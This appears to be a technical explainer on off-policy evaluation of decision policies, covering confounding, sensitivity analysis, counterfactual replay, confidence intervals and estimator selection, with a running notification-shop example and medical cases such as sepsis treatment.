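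The other is a small shift between the policies. Suppose we start from the logged states and actions at one step and follow the target policy to the next, and that in every direction of the feature space, the average squared feature at this next step is at most C_h times as large as in the log for the same step. The bound on the squared error then contains the product of all the C_h. If each is 1.1, the product over 50 steps is 117, the same figure as for trajectory weights, so this route helps only if the shift is very small at nearly every step.

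### Occupancy ratios without Bellman completeness

Van der Laan and Kallus remove the completeness conditions by finding the occupancy ratio through repeated fitting. They begin by giving every logged step a weight of 1. They move the weighted log one step forward, taking each recorded next state and drawing an action from the target policy, and mix the result with starting states in proportions γ and 1 − γ. Then they fit a new weight function that makes the log resemble this mixture as closely as possible, and repeat. The true ratio is the one that this procedure leaves unchanged:

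ω = (1 − γ) ω₀ + γ × (density of the weighted log, moved one step forward, relative to the log),

where ω₀ is the same kind of ratio for the starting states and actions.

The procedure converges because its update shrinks the same distance that its fitting step minimizes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Moving two distributions through the same transitions can't increase the divergence between them, and mixing both with the same starting distribution multiplies it by at most γ. The fitting step doesn't undo this progress if the function class contains the true ratio. Fitted Q evaluation lacks this match because its regression measures error on the logged data, while the Bellman update is stable when error is measured on the states the target policy visits.

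The method thus requires the ratio to be realizable, exactly or approximately, instead of requiring Bellman completeness and a rich class of test functions. In the seven-state example, using the fitted ratio as regression weights lowers the factor per round from 2.1 to 0.8, so fitted Q evaluation converges. In a second test with 10,000 recorded steps, the typical error of fitted Q evaluation was about 42,000 without weights and 0.052 with the new ones. A minimax method for the Q-function did better, with an error of 0.025. When the researchers simply weighted the rewards, their error was 0.428, against 0.319 for an older minimax method. They had tuned the competing methods' test functions favourably, which is hard to do when the true answer is unknown. The new method mainly offers a guarantee under weaker conditions.

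It still needs coverage, meaning that the log must include the target policy's starting states and actions, and every state and action the target policy can reach in one step from those in the log. The true ratio must be positive wherever the log has records and not come close to zero too often. The logarithms of the candidate ratios must form a bounded convex class, and the initial and one-step ratios can't have very heavy tails. Policies trained hard on a proxy are often nearly deterministic, and Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that estimating the ratio for such policies, or when overlap is weak, may be at least as hard as estimating the Q-function.

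One proposed method for logs with gaps counts only the reward the target policy earns before it first reaches a state and action that the logs don't cover. If rewards can't be negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. The method also estimates how much of the policy's discounted time falls after that point. If that share is one fifth and no notification sells to more than 10% of customers, the true value is between the lower bound and 0.02 purchases per notification above it. That range is about three quarters of the 0.0265 purchases per notification that the shop loses by switching to its target policy.

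## What if the records leave out something that mattered?

The shop's old policy chose notifications at random. Suppose instead that it checked whether each customer had left something in their shopping basket, but never recorded what it found. To keep the table small, suppose also that it sent only A and C. Half of the customers had something in their basket. The policy sent C to nine in ten of them and to one in ten of the other customers, and it sent A to the rest. The purchase rate would still be 0.05 if everyone received A and 0.02 if everyone received C.

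| Customers | Received A | Bought after A | Received C | Bought after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something in the basket | 500 | 40 (8%) | 4,500 | 162 (3.6%) |
| Empty basket | 4,500 | 90 (2%) | 500 | 2 (0.4%) |
| All, as the log shows them | 5,000 | 130 (2.6%) | 5,000 | 164 (3.3%) |

A sells more than C in both groups, but C went to people who were more likely to buy anyway. An analyst who sees only the bottom row therefore estimates both propensities at 0.5 and wrongly concludes that C sells more.

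A larger log makes this worse because it reduces the uncertainty around C's apparent lead without correcting the lead itself, which is 0.0068 ± 0.0066 with 10,000 records and 0.0068 ± 0.0007 with a million. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because a model fitted to the log predicts the same misleading rates. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that neither the outcome model nor the weights can correct for a cause that is missing from the data.

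However, the shop could have avoided the problem without storing the basket. If the system had saved the probability it actually used for each notification, 0.9 or 0.1, weighting would have given 40/0.1 + 90/0.9 = 500 purchases for A and 162/0.9 + 2/0.1 = 200 for C, which are the true totals. When people make the decisions, nobody can save that probability.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes a reversal of this kind in medicine. Doctors increasingly prescribed hormone therapy at menopause to prevent chronic disease, partly because observational studies suggested that it protected against coronary heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a clinical trial in parallel. The observational study showed 40–50% fewer cases of heart disease among women on the therapy, but in the trial, researchers had to stop the hormone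 treatment early because heart disease had become dangerously frequent. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Without any limit on the hidden cause, the log says very little about a policy's value. Analysts therefore assume a limit and work out the range of values that remains, which is called sensitivity analysis. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, build on a popular version, the marginal sensitivity model that Tan introduced in 2006. Write π₀(a | x) for the propensity estimated from the log and π₀(a | x, u) for the true propensity, which also depends on the hidden cause *u*. The model assumes that the odds of the action differ by at most a factor Γ:

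1/Γ ≤ [π₀(a | x, u) / (1 − π₀(a | x, u))] ÷ [π₀(a | x) / (1 − π₀(a | x))] ≤ Γ.

The correct inverse propensity therefore lies between 1 + (1/π₀(a | x) − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/π₀(a | x) − 1). In the shop, the estimated propensity is 0.5, so the analyst would give each record a weight of 2, but the correct weight could be anything from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ. She finds the weights in this range that minimize the policy's value, then those that maximize it, keeping their average at 2 in both cases.

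| Γ | Purchases if everyone receives A | Purchases if everyone receives C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 1.26 | 0.023 to 0.029 | 0.029 to 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.020 to 0.039 | 0.025 to 0.049 |
| 9 | 0.014 to 0.130 | 0.018 to 0.164 |
| No limit | 0.013 to 0.513 | 0.016 to 0.516 |

The two ranges meet at Γ = 1.26. C's lead disappears if customers who were going to buy had a 56% chance of receiving C instead of 50%. Namkoong and colleagues use "design sensitivity" for the value of Γ at which a bound crosses such a threshold. The value here is so low that the manager should put little trust in C's lead. The basket itself corresponds to Γ = 9.

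These ranges depend on Γ, which can't be estimated from the log. At Γ = 2, the range for A ends at 0.039, below the true value of 0.050. Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing Γ with the help of people who know how the decisions were made, such as the doctors.

The bounds can also guide training. Kallus and Zhou's 2018 method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current practice. In the shop, once Γ exceeds 1.26, C's worst case no longer exceeds the old policy's 0.0294 purchases, so the method would keep the old policy, avoiding the harm from C but missing the gain from A. In a case study built on the hormone data, policies learned in the usual way did harm, while this method could improve on the baseline.

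According to *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), early methods for computing these bounds used linear programming and gave overly pessimistic lower bounds. Dorn and Guo characterised the exact bound in 2022. A sharper bound gives a narrower range under the same assumption, but the analyst still has to defend her choice of Γ.

### Hidden causes in long sequences

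Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which no action has any effect. Half of the people are lucky and have an outcome of 1, the rest have an outcome of 0, and the logging policy chooses action 1 slightly more often for lucky people. If it does so with probability 55% for lucky people and 45% for the rest, the estimated value of always choosing action 1, with unlimited records, is 0.55 for one decision, 0.88 for ten and 0.98 for twenty. The true value is 0.5 in every case. The estimate is too high because people who received action 1 many times in a row are mostly lucky (nearly all of them after twenty decisions), and the analyst attributes their good outcomes to the action.

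In this example Γ is 1.5, but Namkoong and colleagues define Γ differently. They compare the odds of an action between two values of the hidden cause, instead of comparing one value with the average. By their definition the basket has a Γ of 81 instead of 9, so a "safe" Γ in one model may mean something quite different in the other.

Useful bounds are possible if the hidden cause affects only one known decision. For example, when a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) arrives in hospital, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis and the antibiotics, and the heart failure may go unrecorded. Namkoong and colleagues assume that later decisions follow standard protocols based on recorded vital signs and laboratory results. A crude lower bound divides every positive result by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. Their tighter bound applies a worst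 case only to patients who did not receive the action being evaluated, and it requires that if some results are over-represented, others are under-represented. They compute it with a regression in which results below the prediction count Γ times as much as those above.

They tested both bounds in a sepsis simulator with a true Γ of 5, comparing a policy that gave antibiotics on arrival with one that didn't. The tighter bounds separated the two policies up to Γ = 5.6, enough to identify the better one, while the crude bounds already failed to separate them at Γ = 1.75. Beyond about ten decisions, though, the policies overlapped too little for reliable estimates.

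In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) consider processes with no fixed end. They search over all occupancy ratios consistent with the log and a chosen Γ, and report the lowest and highest policy values. The hidden cause may be a fixed trait of each person, such as socio-economic status, or may vary independently from step to step. It can't be something that past actions influence, such as a customer's trust. Kallus and Zhou warn that without this restriction, the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative".

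### Instruments and indirect measurements

Extra data can sometimes replace a guess about Γ. Bibaut and colleagues used past experiments as instruments for short-term results. An analyst can also look for an instrument for the action itself. That instrument must change how often people receive the action, be independent of the hidden causes of the result, and affect the result only through the action.

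Suppose the shop's traffic splits at random between two servers, and a rounding difference makes one of them send C five percentage points more often, regardless of what is in the basket. Customers on that server buy 0.0015 less on average. Dividing that change, −0.0015, by 0.05 gives −0.03, the true difference between C and A. If the server had shifted only customers with something in their basket, the same division would give −0.044, the effect in that group. An instrument gives the effect only for people whose treatment it changed, so the analyst needs a further assumption to apply the result to everyone else. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) applies instruments to policy evaluation.

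Another option is to measure the hidden state indirectly, as Hung and Chen do with test scores and survey answers. Statisticians also call these measurements proxies, but policies aren't trained to raise them. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (Miao, Qi and Zhang, 2022) applies the idea to sequences of decisions, again with two kinds of measurement. The first can be related to the action only through the recorded and hidden state. The second can be related to the reward only through that state and the action.

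In the shop, the measurement unrelated to the notification might be whether the customer searched the site last week. Suppose 80% of customers with something in their basket did so, and 30% of the others. The analyst looks for a bridge function, which assigns a number to each search result so that the average in each basket group equals that group's true purchase rate. For A, the numbers are 0.104 for customers who searched and −0.016 for those who didn't:

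- something in the basket: 0.8 × 0.104 + 0.2 × (−0.016) = 0.08
- empty basket: 0.3 × 0.104 + 0.7 × (−0.016) = 0.02

Neither number is a purchase rate, and one is negative, but their average over all customers is 0.050, the correct value of A.

The analyst can't see the baskets, so she uses the other measurement to find the two numbers. This might be a tag that the old system assigned partly based on customers' baskets and never showed to them. Among customers with a given tag who received A, the average of the bridge function must equal the purchase rate. Two tags therefore give two equations for the two numbers. If the tag is only weakly related to the basket, the equations are nearly identical, and small errors in the purchase rates cause large errors in the answer.

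For a sequence of decisions, Miao and colleagues solve such equations backwards from the last step, and the history before each step can serve as the tag. Errors from weak measurements could grow exponentially with the number of steps, but their analysis gives conditions under which the growth is only polynomial. The analyst must still argue from knowledge of the system that each measurement satisfies the method's independence assumptions.

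### Replaying a single case

If a policy claims to save patients who died, a doctor may want to check those patients one by one. Oberst and Sontag produce the claims with a model of how patients' states change, learned from the log. If the next state is *j* with probability pⱼ, their model chooses

next state = argmaxⱼ (log pⱼ + gⱼ),

where the gⱼ are independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution. The choice of distribution ensures that each state occurs with exactly its probability pⱼ.

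The numbers gⱼ represent the patient's luck that the model doesn't explain. For each recorded step, the analyst draws sets of these numbers and keeps the sets that would have produced the recorded next state. She then replaces the probabilities with those for the new policy's action, leaves the gⱼ unchanged and finds the highest total again. Repeating this for each step to the end of the episode gives an alternative history for the same patient, identical to the real one until the new policy first chooses a different action. Repeated draws give several such histories. She can then send the cases with the largest claimed gains to a doctor for review.

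Other models fit the same data equally well but disagree about individual patients. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the recorded treatment and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under an alternative. The patient moved to state 2. Suppose the next state is chosen by laying the states end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and drawing one random point. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.50, so the patient would have moved to state 3 under the alternative treatment. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the patient would have moved to state 4. In the Gumbel model, the patient would still have moved to state 2 with probability 0.77, and to state 4 with probability 0.23. All three models give the same probabilities for each treatment, so even a perfect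 randomized trial could not distinguish between them.

Oberst and Sontag rule out the move to state 3 with counterfactual stability, their extension of monotonicity. Under this condition, a patient's result can change only if the new treatment multiplies the probability of the new result by a larger factor than the probability of the original one. State 3 became less likely and state 2 did not, so a move from 2 to 3 would be odd. The condition is reasonable, but it still allows both of the other answers here.

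In their sepsis simulation, the doctors were close to optimal and knew each patient's glucose level and whether she had diabetes, but the learned policy saw neither. Estimates from 1,000 recorded episodes, using either weighted records or the learned model, were higher for the new policy than for the doctors, although the policy was much worse. The replay overestimated the policy just as much on average, but it was still useful because it identified the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had learned that patients usually go home when the other three vital signs are normal and treatment stops.

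The reviewer could find this mistake because the patient's chart contained the glucose readings the model lacked. If nobody had measured glucose, the same episode would have looked like a success. Reviewing individual cases can expose implausible claims, but a policy that passes may still have flaws the chart doesn't show.

### Stating the causal graph

*Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) argues that evaluators should draw a causal graph before choosing an estimator. The graph shows which variables affect which others and where a hidden cause might affect them. The paper also argues that evaluators should state whether they are asking about future patients or past ones, and about individuals, subgroups or the whole population. These questions need different assumptions, and a graph helps show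 whether the available data can answer them.

For example, the manager may ask how many of the 5,000 customers who received C would have bought after A. The confounded log can't answer this, but a randomized trial in which A leads to 0.050 purchases makes it possible. Half of all customers received A in the log and bought at a rate of 0.026, so the rate for the other half must be

(0.050 − 0.5 × 0.026) / 0.5 = 0.074.

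About 370 of them would have bought, compared with the 164 who did. The trial alone would give only the average over all customers, but combined with the log, it also shows that the old system chose the customers on whom C did the most damage.

Parbhoo and colleagues say that if the data can't identify the answer, evaluators should ask whether an experiment is possible, then whether further assumptions or a sensitivity analysis would at least give a range. Recording the missing variable can be enough, and may cost less than a trial. A causal graph can be wrong, but a doctor can point out a missing arrow in it much more easily than find the same omission in a formula for importance weights.

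### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about such evaluations concerns the "AI Clinician", a policy for dosing intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues presented it in 2018 after training it on real intensive-care records. They estimated that it would do better than the doctors, and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

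An unrecorded cause could also produce the mortality figures that seem to confirm the policy. Suppose doctors give unusual doses mainly to patients who look worse than their charts suggest, and the policy recommends the usual doses. Patients whose treatment differs from the recommendation will then die more often, even if the unusual doses helped them. Namkoong and colleagues report that emergency patients often have no earlier record in the hospital's system, and that other illnesses that complicate sepsis often go unrecorded.

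Oberst and Sontag cite Gottesman and colleagues (2019) for three weaknesses of evaluation in this setting: confounding, small effective samples and the difficulty of seeing why a policy scores well. The sample shrinks quickly when a policy recommends a single dose at each decision. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time at each of ten decisions, only about 10 patients in 10,000 would match the policy throughout.

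In the same year, Jeter and colleagues published a critique in which they questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment, and Komorowski and colleagues published a more detailed account of their work. Such an account can clear up misunderstandings about the method, but it can't show that the records contain everything the doctors acted on.

### When the world changes after the log ends

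Even a complete log describes only the past. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) point out that standard estimators calculate what a policy would have earned while the log was being collected, which practitioners then use as a forecast. An earlier method estimates the policy's value in each past period and extends the trend, but each period has few records, and the trend may not continue.

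Shimizu and colleagues use repeating patterns, such as weekdays, seasons and holidays. To forecast purchases on a future Saturday, the shop would weight only the records from past Saturdays and use a model to predict how the coming one will differ. The remaining bias is the real change between past and future Saturdays minus the change the model predicts. Finer categories make the days in each more alike but leave fewer records per category. With 10,000 records spread evenly over the week, about 1,430 fall on Saturdays, and the weights for the original target policy reduce these to an effective sample of about 176.

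Seasonal patterns can't predict changes that the new policy itself causes. Boeken and colleagues give figures for their example of a risk alarm retrained on records collected while it was preventing bad outcomes. Before the alarm is introduced, about half of the people have a bad outcome. The first version reduces this to about 1 in 33, but the retrained version stops flagging the people at risk, and bad outcomes rise again. A test on held-out records from the same period would not reveal the problem, because the retrained model predicts those records well.

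Boeken and colleagues show that a causal graph alone isn't enough to estimate the effect of introducing such a system. Engineers need to either randomize its introduction or measure, with and without the system, variables that account for its whole effect on the outcome. This is another form of the surrogacy problem. Measuring what staff do after a warning, together with the facts of the case, might be enough.

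A policy can also change the conditions for everyone. Job training may help each trainee find work when few people receive it, but if thousands do, they compete for the same vacancies. Guo, Jordan and Zhou describe a similar case in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*, where a ride-hailing firm's incentives affect individual drivers, but its revenue depends on how it then matches drivers with riders. In such cases, averaging the individual effects doesn't give the policy's value.

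Guo and colleagues estimate how a policy changes each person's costs or results, then calculate the best matching under the market's constraints. This adds another error, because the matching that looks cheapest tends to be one whose costs the analyst has underestimated. They correct for this, but their answer still depends on describing the market correctly. The shop would face a small version of the same problem if it had only 300 items in stock. Sending A to 10,000 customers would then produce 500 attempted purchases but only 300 sales, even if every purchase rate in the log were correct.

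## How often are the estimates right?

We could check every estimate for the shop because we made up its true rates. In a simulator, researchers can check an estimate against the average result of running the target policy thousands of times. With real customers or patients, they need records from a second policy or a live test. These are harder to get, so much of the published evidence comes from simulators.

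### Results in simulators

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 estimators in eight environments, from small graphs to the Atari game Enduro. Its benchmark, COBS, generates a new log for each test, so researchers can control how much the target policy differs from the policy that produced the log. The team ran the target policy 10,000 times to find its true value. They repeated each experiment ten times and counted how often each estimator's error came within 10% of the lowest error.

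No estimator consistently performed best. The most successful was MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation. MAGIC uses the doubly robust correction for part of a trajectory and the model alone for the rest. The combination was near the top in only 30% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q evaluation alone and 19% for the occupancy-ratio method of Liu and colleagues.

Estimators that combined weights with a model did much better than models alone when the researchers hid part of the state, but often did worse when the environment was random and the log was small. In Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps, none of the direct methods convincingly beat the plain average of the logged results, which ignores the target policy.

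Voloshin and colleagues also tested the common belief that long sequences are the main source of error. Probability ratios of 2 over eight steps and ratios of 4 over four steps both multiply to 256, so the mismatch between the policies is the same by this measure. In an experiment of this kind, lengthening the sequence increased the error tenfold, while making the policies differ more at each step increased it a hundredfold. This is a problem for policies trained hard on a proxy, which may differ sharply from the old policy at every decision.

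In six of the benchmark's eight environments, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. This limits how well the benchmark applies to a shop, whose customers are less predictable.

### Wrong values in the right order

COBS measures errors in the estimated value. A manager who only wants to choose the best of several policies cares more about their ranking, which can be right even when the estimated values are wrong. We can see this in the shop example by capping the weights at 3 and comparing the old policy, the modest policy that mostly sends B, and the target policy.

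| Policy | True purchases | Capped estimate | True clicks | Capped estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.1475 | 0.1475 |
| Old | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Target | 0.0235 | 0.0115 | 0.2825 | 0.1025 |

For purchases, the capped estimate for the target policy is half the true value, but the estimator still ranks the policies correctly. For clicks, the same estimator ranks the best policy last. The cap lowers the estimates for policies that differ a lot from the old one, which doesn't harm the ranking if those policies are in fact worse.

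Researchers measure how well an estimator ranks policies by the correlation between the estimated and true orders, or by regret, the value lost by running the top-scoring policy instead of the best one. The capped estimator's ranking for purchases here is perfect by either measure. But a correct ranking isn't enough if the manager also wants to know whether a new policy is worth its cost.

### Comparisons with live policies

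If a company has run two policies, an analyst can estimate the value of one from the other's records and compare the estimate with the results in the first policy's own records. The Open Bandit data, which Saito and colleagues released in 2020, allow this test because they come from a fashion retailer that ran more than one policy. Saito and colleagues later proposed using such tests to choose estimators. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, object that the best estimator for a policy the company has already run may not be the best for a new one.

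Policies that keep learning after launch are even harder to evaluate. Kato and colleagues point out that such a policy would have produced a different history from the one in the log, because it adjusts its choices to its own earlier results. An analyst can't reconstruct that history, so she can only evaluate a frozen version of the policy. Gilotte and colleagues noted the same problem in experiments in 2018.

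Guha and Pathak (2025) compared estimates with live A/B tests in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments*. They studied policies for deciding how much to pay in auctions. One earlier test had compared policies X and Y, and another had compared X and Z. They wanted to predict how Y would do against Z without running a third test.

They trained a model to imitate Y's payments and used it to estimate what Y would have achieved in place of X in the second test. They then compared the predicted differences between Y and Z with the differences measured in a live test of the two. They predicted the right direction of the difference for the metrics they examined. Treating payments as continuous amounts instead of sorting them into bins reduced the average percentage error by about 20%.

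This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of two policies, and a coin toss would pick the better one half the time. Metrics such as units acquired and returns also tend to move together, so agreement on several of them adds less evidence than it seems to. To know how often offline estimates identify the better policy, we would need many pairs of policies, including some where the new policy did worse in the live test.

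### Intervals that are too wide or too narrow

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of logs. The intervals we have used so far assume that the estimate is normally distributed. Concentration bounds don't need this assumption, but they need a limit on how large any single weighted result can be. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest, gives a margin of

b √( log(2/δ) / 2n ),

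where *b* is the distance between the smallest and largest possible weighted result and δ is the accepted probability of error, here 0.05. For the change in the shop's purchases, a single record contributes between −0.92 and 8, so *b* is 8.92.

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the measured variance s²:

√( 2s² log(4/δ) / n ) + 7b log(4/δ) / 3(n − 1).

The largest possible result now appears only in the second term, which shrinks faster as the log grows. With typical data, the margins around the estimated change of −0.0265 purchases are as follows.

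| Method | 500 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | ±0.036 | ±0.008 |
| Hoeffding | ±0.54 | ±0.12 |
| Empirical Bernstein | ±0.24 | ±0.021 |

With 10,000 records, the Bernstein bound is still narrow enough to show that the target policy loses sales. With 500 records, neither bound is useful to the manager. The bounds are much wider for sequences, because the largest weight after five notifications is 9⁵, or 59,049. If the outcome is one purchase or none at the end, Hoeffding's margin with 10,000 customers is about 800 purchases per customer.

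Thomas and colleagues introduced high-confidence off-policy evaluation in 2015 to obtain guarantees of this kind. A cautious manager can require the lower limit for a new policy to exceed the old policy's value. Capping the weights helps here if results can't be negative, because it can then only reduce the average, so a lower limit for the capped average is also a lower limit for the true value. But to show that a policy does harm, she needs an upper limit, and capping can make that too low.

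The bootstrap instead estimates uncertainty by resampling. The analyst draws records from the log at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until she has a new log of the same size. She repeats this perhaps a thousand times, calculates the estimate each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling can't add events that the log lacks. As we saw, in 37% of the shop's 500-record logs, no customer buys after C. Logs resampled from these also have no purchases after C, so the interval for the target policy runs from about 0.003 to 0.008 purchases, far below the true 0.0235. An interval labelled 95% therefore contains the true value in at most 63% of logs this size.

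The bootstrap also reproduces a fitted model's errors. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested it with Q-functions in three simulators and on hospital records. The intervals missed the true value in all three simulators.

Their own methods add artificial trajectories from a generative model. One of them estimates the average value of a policy by running it in the model and then correcting the result with real records:

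average return in the model + average of (ρJ − J̃).

Here *J* is the total reward of a real trajectory, ρ its importance weight, and J̃ the model's average return from the same starting state. The correction resembles the doubly robust one. The researchers fit the model on half the log, calculate the correction on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

In the sepsis care simulator, where the policy's true value was −0.56, adding artificial trajectories to a weighted estimate without the correction gave an interval 0.008 wide, which missed the true value. The corrected interval was 1.19 wide and contained it, while ordinary weighting with a normal approximation gave an interval 1.58 wide. Over repeated runs in the four settings, the corrected intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time.

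Many of these intervals are still too wide to guide a decision. In an inventory problem with a true value of about −429, the corrected interval was 1,918 wide. For a simulated running robot, it was 282 wide around a value of 1,976. That is more useful, but ordinary weighting did equally well. Extra trajectories help most when the environment is random and the model is good.

A second method gives an interval for one starting state. It collects the differences between real and artificial returns, weights them to match the target policy, and takes a band that contains most of them. For the robot, this band was only 40 wide. But the interval contained the true value in only 92% of runs for the robot and for sepsis, slightly below the intended 95%.

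Both methods depend on accurate propensities. In the inventory problem, the logging policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When the researchers shifted most of these figures by 0.01, coverage fell from 96% to 90% for the average value and from 98% to 84% for a single starting state.

Mandyam and colleagues recommend calculating both the bootstrap interval and their corrected one and using the narrower. This is risky because a log that lacks a rare but important event can produce a narrow interval. Even if each method's interval covers the true value 95% of the time, the narrower of the two may do so less often. Choosing one method before looking at the results avoids this problem.

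### Choosing an estimator without the right answer

Most of these estimators have settings, such as a cap or the size of a neural network. In ordinary prediction, an analyst would try several settings and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out records, which contain the right answers. No record contains the target policy's value, so the analyst can't measure an estimate's error this way. Voloshin and colleagues therefore took their settings from publications, released code or the methods' authors. More recently, researchers have tried to choose settings using the log itself.

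Cief and colleagues use a noisy but unbiased estimate in place of the policy's unknown true value. They split the log at random, run each candidate estimator on one part, and calculate an IPS or doubly robust estimate, called the validator, on the other. They then record the squared difference between each candidate's estimate and the validator. After repeating this ten times, they choose the candidate with the lowest average squared difference plus one standard error and recalculate its estimate on the whole log.

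This can work because, averaged over many logs, the squared difference equals

candidate's bias² + candidate's variance + validator's variance.

The first two terms are the error we want to minimize, and the third is only noise from the validator. The method gives the larger part of the log to the more variable of the two estimates, so that neither becomes too noisy.

Suppose that in the shop we use IPS as the validator to choose between IPS itself and the version with weights capped at 3. With 500 records, the expected squared difference is about 0.0013 for IPS and 0.0009 for the capped version. With 10,000 records, it is 0.00007 for IPS and 0.00018 for the capped version. So the method tends to choose the capped version for the small log and IPS for the large one, which is right in both cases. But the splits all come from one log, so if that log has no purchases after C, more splits won't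 reveal the mistake.

Cief and colleagues tested the method in 90 conditions, combining different policies with logs made from nine classification datasets. Where theory-based settings existed, they generally did best, and cross-validation often matched them. When the researchers chose the estimator and its settings together, the mean squared error was about a tenth of that from an earlier selection method, which creates artificial policies from the log. The outcomes were less random than purchases, as in other tests on classification data.

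They also found that a biased validator tends to select estimators with a similar bias. Suppose the shop used its click-based model as the validator. The model predicts 0.105 purchases for the target policy, so it would rank the SWITCH estimate of 0.1055 above the correct estimate of 0.0235. To choose an estimator for purchases, the shop needs a validator that uses recorded purchases.

### Bellman tournaments

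For sequences, the weights in an unbiased validator can become enormous. Analysts might instead check how well each fitted Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation on held-out steps. They would compare the predicted value of each step with the recorded reward plus the predicted value of the next step, square the difference, and choose the function with the lowest average. This method can favour the wrong function even with unlimited data.

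Suppose a notification today leaves a customer trusting or wary with equal probability. Tomorrow, a trusting customer spends 1 and a wary one spends nothing. The correct values are 0.5 today, 1 for a trusting customer and 0 for a wary one. Another function gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25.

The correct function has no error tomorrow, but today it is always off by 0.5, because the customer turns out either trusting or wary. Its average squared error over the two days is 0.125. The wrong function is off by 0.25 on both days, so its average squared error is 0.0625, half as much. It has the lower error because it understates how much tomorrow's result varies.

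In their Bellman tournaments, Van der Laan and colleagues compare each candidate with every other one. At each held-out step, they multiply the candidate's error by the difference between the two candidates' predictions, then average over all steps. Because they don't square the error, random errors that are too high on some steps and too low on others cancel out. They then subtract a penalty from the size of this average. The penalty grows with the difference between the candidates, so that a very poor rival can't unfairly make a good candidate look bad. They choose the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

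In our example, the correct function's errors average to zero in each situation, so its worst score is zero. The wrong function scores 0.031 against the correct one before the penalty and 0.023 after it, so we choose the correct function.

In 2026, van der Laan and colleagues tested two versions, one of which also weights the steps by an estimated occupancy ratio. They ran both on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper and on 220 settings based on target policies from the 2021 deep off-policy evaluation benchmark (DOPE). The table gives the average error of the selected estimate, in units of reward for Hopper and, for DOPE, as a share of the range between the lowest and highest policy values in each environment.

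| Selection method | Hopper, main settings | Hopper, poor coverage | DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman tournament | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Weighted Bellman tournament | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| Older tournament, normalized | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Older tournament, unnormalized | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

On Hopper's main settings, the new tournament's error was about a quarter of the error from choosing by squared error. On DOPE the tournament still did better than squared error, but the results were poor. If we knew the range of policy values and always guessed its midpoint, we could never be wrong by more than 0.5, yet the average error was about 0.6 with every tournament. All 60 candidates in each setting came from fitted Q evaluation, and choosing carefully among them can't help much if they are all far off. The estimates might still rank policies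 well if their errors go in the same direction, but the table only covers errors in value.

Weighting helped when the researchers made sure the log covered the target policy. In one set of tests, about one trajectory in ten or eleven followed the target policy, and the weighted tournament had a lower average error than the unweighted one and both older versions at every sample size they plotted.

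### When the best score is too good

Even an unbiased estimator gives misleading results if the manager scores many policies on the same records and keeps the best. Suppose the shop sends each of 20 new headlines to 500 randomly chosen customers, and every headline has a true purchase rate of 5%. We expect 25 purchases per headline, but by chance the best of the 20 will have 34.5 on average, a rate of 6.9%.

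Each estimate is unbiased on its own, because each headline was as likely to be lucky as unlucky, but the manager introduces bias by looking only at the winner. In 22% of such experiments, at least one headline looks significantly better than 5% by the usual 95% interval. Widening all 20 intervals by about half would prevent most of these false discoveries, but the winner's estimate would still be too high.

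Choosing the headline with the highest estimate favours headlines with few records. If the shop sent some headlines to 900 customers each and others to 100, the estimates for the second group would vary three times as much, so the winner would usually come from that group.

Choosing a headline by its clicks can inflate the estimate for purchases. Suppose all 20 headlines also have the same click rate of 13.5%, and 37% of those who click buy. The headline with the most clicks will have about 82 instead of the expected 67.5. Some of the extra clicks lead to purchases, so this headline will also have about 30 purchases instead of 25. The manager sees a rise in both the proxy and the outcome, although all the headlines are equally effective.

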